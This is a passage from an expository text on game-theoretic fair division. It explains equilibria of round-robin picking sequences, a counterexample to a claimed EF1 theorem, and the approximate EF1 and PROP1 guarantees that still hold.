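The proof uses only the agents' rankings, so the bluff profile is an equilibrium whatever exact values they place on the items. The profile also has all the fairness properties of sincere picking. Every recursively balanced sequence therefore has at least one equilibrium that is EF1.

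### Other equilibria

The same game can have less attractive equilibria. For two agents, Aziz and colleagues found a second equilibrium, in which both submit the items in the order they would pick them in an SPE. For the heirs this ranking is painting, ring, clock. Alice then gets the painting and the clock, as in turn-by-turn play, and Bob gets the ring.

With three agents, strategic play can leave everyone worse off than sincere picking. Aziz and colleagues show this with the draft of six athletes, in which each manager missed out on a better athlete because of strategic play. Suppose the managers submit these rankings for the order ABCABC.

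| | Submitted ranking | Athletes received | Athletes under sincere picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | c, f, a, b, d, e | c, a | a, b |
| Bob | b, a, e, c, d, f | b, e | e, f |
| Carol | f, e, d, a, b, c | f, d | c, d |

Alice would rather have a and b, but Bob has put both at the top of his list, so whichever she takes first, he takes the other. Bob would rather have e and f, but Carol has put those at the top of her list, so he can't get both either. No player can do better by changing strategy alone.

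An agent who can announce her ranking before the others choose theirs may gain by threatening to take an item she ranks low. In another example by Aziz and colleagues, the order is ABAB, Alice ranks four items a, d, c, b and Bob ranks them a, b, d, c. Normally Alice gets a and c. Bob knows she ranks b last, so he takes d first and leaves b for his second pick. If she commits to the ranking a, b, d, c, Bob has to take b at once or lose it, and she gets a and d.

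### Finding an equilibrium or a best response

Aziz and colleagues showed that if agents, one after another, keep switching to rankings that serve them better, they may never reach an equilibrium, even when there are only two agents. In their example, Alice and Bob take turns picking from ten items. Alice ranks them 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 7, 8, 1, 2, and Bob ranks them 9, 10, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4.

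| Who has just changed rankings | Alice's items | Bob's items |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 |
| Bob | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| Alice | 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 |
| Bob | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

In the first row, Bob protects his favourites, 9 and 10, by ranking them first. But Alice has ranked them last, so he can take 6 before them. Alice responds by moving 9 and 10 up her list, and gets both. Bob goes back to ranking them first. Alice then returns to her earlier ranking, which gets her 7 instead of 1, and the cycle starts again.

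Finding the best ranking for one agent can also be hard. In 2014 Bouveret and Lang published a method that they believed did this quickly when the other agents' rankings are known. *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Bouveret, Lang and colleagues, 2016) gave an example where the method fails and proved the problem NP-complete. The method's results for two agents still hold, and *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (2019) gave a polynomial-time method for any fixed number of agents.

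With many agents, computing a whole equilibrium can be easier than computing one agent's best response. Best responses are hard to compute when the opponents' rankings differ, but in the bluff profile the other agents all submit the same list and so behave like a single opponent.

If preferences are submodular, there may be no pure Nash equilibrium. The 2023 paper by Amanatidis and colleagues gives an example that can be pictured as two red and two blue items, divided in the order ABAB. Alice wants two items of the same colour and Bob wants one of each. Either both get matching pairs or both get mixed pairs, so one of them always gets a value of 3 instead of 4, and that agent can always get 4 by changing their ranking. If the agents pick turn by turn instead, a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists.

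### A theorem about every equilibrium

The bluff profile shows that one equilibrium is fair, but agents might end up in a different one. In *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2021) announced a stronger result, that every pure Nash equilibrium of round-robin is EF1 when preferences are additive. A journal published the full version in 2024. The result made the lack of a strategy-proof alternative seem almost unimportant, because strategic agents would undo one another's manipulations well enough to preserve fairness. Later papers relied on it, including the September 2026 paper by Goldberg and colleagues.

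In October 2026, Aziz and five of the theorem's six authors showed that it is false. In the counterexample by Amanatidis and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Carol divide eight items in the order ABCABCAB. Alice and Carol each value all items equally. Bob values a, b and c at 8 each, x, y and z at 5 each, and p and q at 2 each. They submit these rankings.

| | Submitted ranking | Items received |
|---|---|---|
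| Alice | a, b, c, x, y, z, p, q | a, b, c |
| Bob | x, y, z, a, b, c, p, q | x, y, z |
| Carol | p, x, y, q, z, a, b, c | p, q |

Bob values his own items at 15 and Alice's at 24. If any one of Alice's items is removed, he still values the rest at 16, so the allocation is not EF1.

Nobody can gain by submitting a different ranking. Alice always gets three items and Carol two, and neither cares which ones. Bob can't get a, because Alice takes it before his first turn. He also can't get both b and c, because Alice takes one of them on her second turn.

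Suppose Bob tries to get one of these two, say by taking b first. Carol takes p and Alice takes c. If Bob then takes x, Carol takes y and Alice takes z, which leaves him q. His total is 8 + 5 + 2 = 15, the same as before. The result is the same if he takes y or z instead of x, or if he starts with x and takes c on his second turn. To do better he would need b or c and two of x, y and z, but Carol and Alice always take the other two of those three before his final turn. His ranking is therefore a best response.

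The example doesn't depend on anyone being indifferent. If Bob valued x, y and z at 5.1 each, his bundle would be worth 15.3 to him and the best alternative only 15.1, but he would still value Alice's bundle at 16. Alice could like a, b and c best, and Carol p and q, since each would then have her favourites. Carol's ranking would contain a threat like Bob's to take the clock, because she puts x and y above q although she prefers q.

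### Where the old proof failed

In their 2021 proof, Amanatidis and colleagues tried to reduce strategic play to sincere play. The first agent to pick in a round-robin never envies anyone if she ranks the items honestly. They therefore wanted to replace a strategic first agent with an imaginary one who submits an honest ranking and gets the same items. The imaginary agent would value her bundle at the same total as the real agent does, and each item outside it at the same amount. Since the imaginary agent would envy nobody, neither would the real one. The same argument would apply to agents who pick later, because each is the first to pick from the items left at her first turn.

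In the counterexample, no such imaginary Bob exists. After Alice takes a, Bob picks first from the remaining items. Both b and c are still available, so an honest Bob would take x only if it were worth at least 8 to him. At his second turn c is still available, so y would also have to be worth at least 8. Together x and y would be worth at least 16, but his whole bundle is worth only 15.

The proof constructed the imaginary agent by moving value between the items in the real agent's bundle, starting with the last round. For Bob, the first step would raise y to, say, 8.1 and lower z to 1.9. The next step was the claim that, because his ranking is a best response, enough value remains to raise x as well.

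But Bob's ranking is a best response only for his true values. By submitting a different ranking, he could get c, y and q, whose true value to him is 15. After the change to y, they would count as 18.1, while his own bundle would still count as 15. Moving value between items in his bundle keeps its total the same but changes the value of other bundles that contain only some of those items. The 2026 paper locates the error at this step.

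### What remains true

EF1 fails only to a limited extent. An allocation is *α-EF1* if each agent values her own bundle at least α times as much as any other agent's bundle with one suitable item removed. The allocation in the counterexample is 15/16-EF1. The 2023 paper had already shown that every pure Nash equilibrium of round-robin is 1/2-EF1, and the correction by Amanatidis and colleagues extends this to every recursively balanced sequence.

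The proof supposes that Bob puts Alice's items first in his ranking, from his most to his least preferred. In the original allocation, Alice has taken at most r of these items before Bob's rth turn. Bob's new picks may cause some items to be taken earlier than before, but the number of items that have been taken early rises by at most one with each of his turns. It doesn't rise when other agents pick, because an agent whose ranking hasn't changed can only replace one such item with another.

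So at most r + (r − 1) = 2r − 1 of Alice's items are gone before Bob's rth turn, and he can take one at least as good as the 2rth best. By his own valuation, his new bundle is therefore worth at least as much as her second-best, fourth-best, sixth-best items and so on combined. Since her second-best item is worth at least as much as her third-best, her fourth-best at least as much as her fifth-best, and so on, these add up to at least half the value of her bundle without its best item. Bob's original ranking was a best response, so his actual bundle is worth at least as much as the new one.

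Every pure Nash equilibrium of a recursively balanced sequence is also PROP1. In the counterexample, Bob's bundle is even proportional, since he values it at 15 out of a total of 43. The general proof uses a different deviation. Let h be an agent's value for the best item outside their bundle. The agent could first secure all the items in their bundle worth more than h, and then pick honestly. The agent can't lose any of these items by ranking them first.

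Each of his picks is then worth at least as much to him as any other agent's pick one round later. This leaves only the other agents' first items unmatched, and each is worth at most h. So no other bundle is worth more than his new bundle plus h. If V is the value of his new bundle and there are n agents, all the items together are worth at most

V + (n − 1)(V + h) = nV + (n − 1)h.

Dividing by n shows that V + h is at least a 1/n share of the total. His actual bundle is worth at least V, so adding the item worth h would give him at least that share. Picking honestly from the start would not be enough for the proof, because he might lose an item he now holds, and PROP1 allows him to add only one item that he doesn't already hold.

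With two agents, the same inequality shows that Bob values Alice's bundle at no more than V + h, and the item worth h to him is in her bundle. Removing that item ends his envy, so every pure Nash equilibrium between two agents is exactly EF1 under any recursively balanced sequence.

These guarantees also hold approximately if agents don't find their exact best responses. If each agent gets at least a fraction β of what her best ranking would give her, the allocation is β/2-EF1. For example, the allocation is 0.45-EF1 if each agent gets at least 90 percent of what her best ranking would give her.

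### Why the guarantee cannot exceed two thirds

Amanatidis and colleagues also constructed round-robin equilibria with more envy than in the eight-item example. The smallest has five agents and 20 items. Alice holds four items that Bob values at 3 each, and Bob holds four items, h₁ to h₄, that he values at 2 each. He values everything else at 0, while the other agents value all items equally. Bob's bundle is worth 8 to him, and Alice's would still be worth 9 to him with one item removed.

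Alice picks just before Bob in every round, and the other three agents pick after him. Given their rankings, one of these three will take h₁ in round 1, another h₂ in round 2, and the third h₃ in round 3, if the item is still available. Bob normally picks each of these items earlier in the same round.

If Bob instead takes two of Alice's items in the first two rounds, he loses h₁ and h₂ to the agents waiting for them. Alice runs out of her own items after round 2 and takes h₃. Bob can still get h₄, so his total is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, the same as before.

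The construction works for any number of rounds k ≥ 4, with k + 1 agents. Bob then holds 2k points and sees 3(k − 1). With 100 rounds, the ratio is 200/297, or about 0.673. It approaches 2/3 as k grows, so no guarantee for all round-robin equilibria can exceed 2/3. The best possible guarantee lies between 1/2 and 2/3, but Amanatidis and colleagues leave its exact value open. They also ask whether it is the same when the order may change between rounds, and how it depends on the number of agents, which keeps growing in the examples that approach 2/3.

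### Fairness in turn-by-turn play

In turn-by-turn play, an agent can always pick sincerely, so every equilibrium gives her at least what sincere picking would guarantee her whatever the others do. Amanatidis and colleagues note in a 2021 paper that the same argument applies to any guarantee that depends only on an agent's own values, such as a fraction of her maximin share. EF1 is less secure because it also depends on what the others hold.

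Goldberg and colleagues used this idea to prove that, in round-robin with additive preferences, the agent who picks first gets at least 1/n of the total value in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. She can secure that much by picking sincerely, because she then envies nobody.

With two agents, it follows that every SPE is EF1. Alice gets at least half of the total value, so she doesn't envy Bob. After her first pick, Bob picks first from the remaining items and gets at least half of their value, so he wouldn't envy Alice if her first item were removed.

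With any number of agents n, every SPE is PROP1. Suppose Carol picks third. At her first turn two items are gone, and she gets at least 1/n of the value of the rest. If she values the better of the two missing items at g, together they are worth at most 2g to her, so excluding them lowers her 1/n share by at most 2g/n, which is less than g. Adding the better one to her bundle would therefore give her at least 1/n of the total value. The same argument works for any position, because fewer than n items are taken before an agent's first turn.

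EF1 can fail with three agents, however. Goldberg and colleagues found the following example with nine items and the order ABCABCABC.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | a₅ | a₆ | a₇ | a₈ | a₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 19 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Carol | 13 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

An exhaustive computer search showed that all SPEs lead to the same allocation. Carol gets 26 points, but she values Alice's bundle at 27 even without its best item. The result doesn't depend on ties, because adding a different small amount to the value of each item leaves the allocation unchanged.

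A comparison with sincere picking shows how the envy arises.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Carol's value for Alice's bundle without its best item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere picking | a₁, a₂, a₄: 42 | a₃, a₅, a₆: 14 | a₇, a₈, a₉: 25 | 23 |
| SPE | a₁, a₂, a₈: 40 | a₃, a₆, a₉: 12 | a₄, a₅, a₇: 26 | 27 |

Carol is the only one who does better in the SPE, but her envy also violates EF1. On one equilibrium path, Alice opens with a₈ and Bob takes a₆. If Carol then took a₂, which is worth 14 to her, Alice would take a₁, and Carol would finish with a₂, a₇ and the worthless a₉, for a total of 25. That allocation would be EF1 from Carol's point of view.

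Carol can raise her total from 25 to 26 by leaving both a₁ and a₂ for Alice, who then has no turn left for a₄. Carol takes a₇ first and a₅ in the second round. At the end, Bob has to choose between a₉, worth 1 to him, and a₄, worth nothing to him, so he takes a₉ and leaves a₄ for Carol. However, Alice now holds three items that Carol values at 13 or more.

Goldberg and colleagues report that another group, including Amanatidis and Birmpas, independently found a similar example. It is still unclear how far an SPE can fall short of EF1. The proof of the 1/2 guarantee for advance rankings doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes that the other agents' rankings stay fixed when one agent deviates.

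### The remaining difference between the two forms of play

Goldberg and colleagues presented their example as a difference between the two forms of play, relying on the 2024 version of the theorem, which said that every equilibrium with advance rankings is EF1. That claim has since been withdrawn, so the contrast no longer holds in this form. With three agents, EF1 can fail in equilibrium whether or not the agents see one another's picks.

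When players submit rankings in advance, the bluff profile is always an EF1 equilibrium, but in turn-by-turn play there may be no SPE that is EF1. For the nine items, the bluff profile would give the sincere allocation, which is EF1 but gives Carol one point less.

This difference depends on which threats are credible. Agents who see every pick could also plan to follow the bluff profile's common list. Their plans would form a Nash equilibrium, as the alphabetical plans do in the heirs' game, but not necessarily an SPE.
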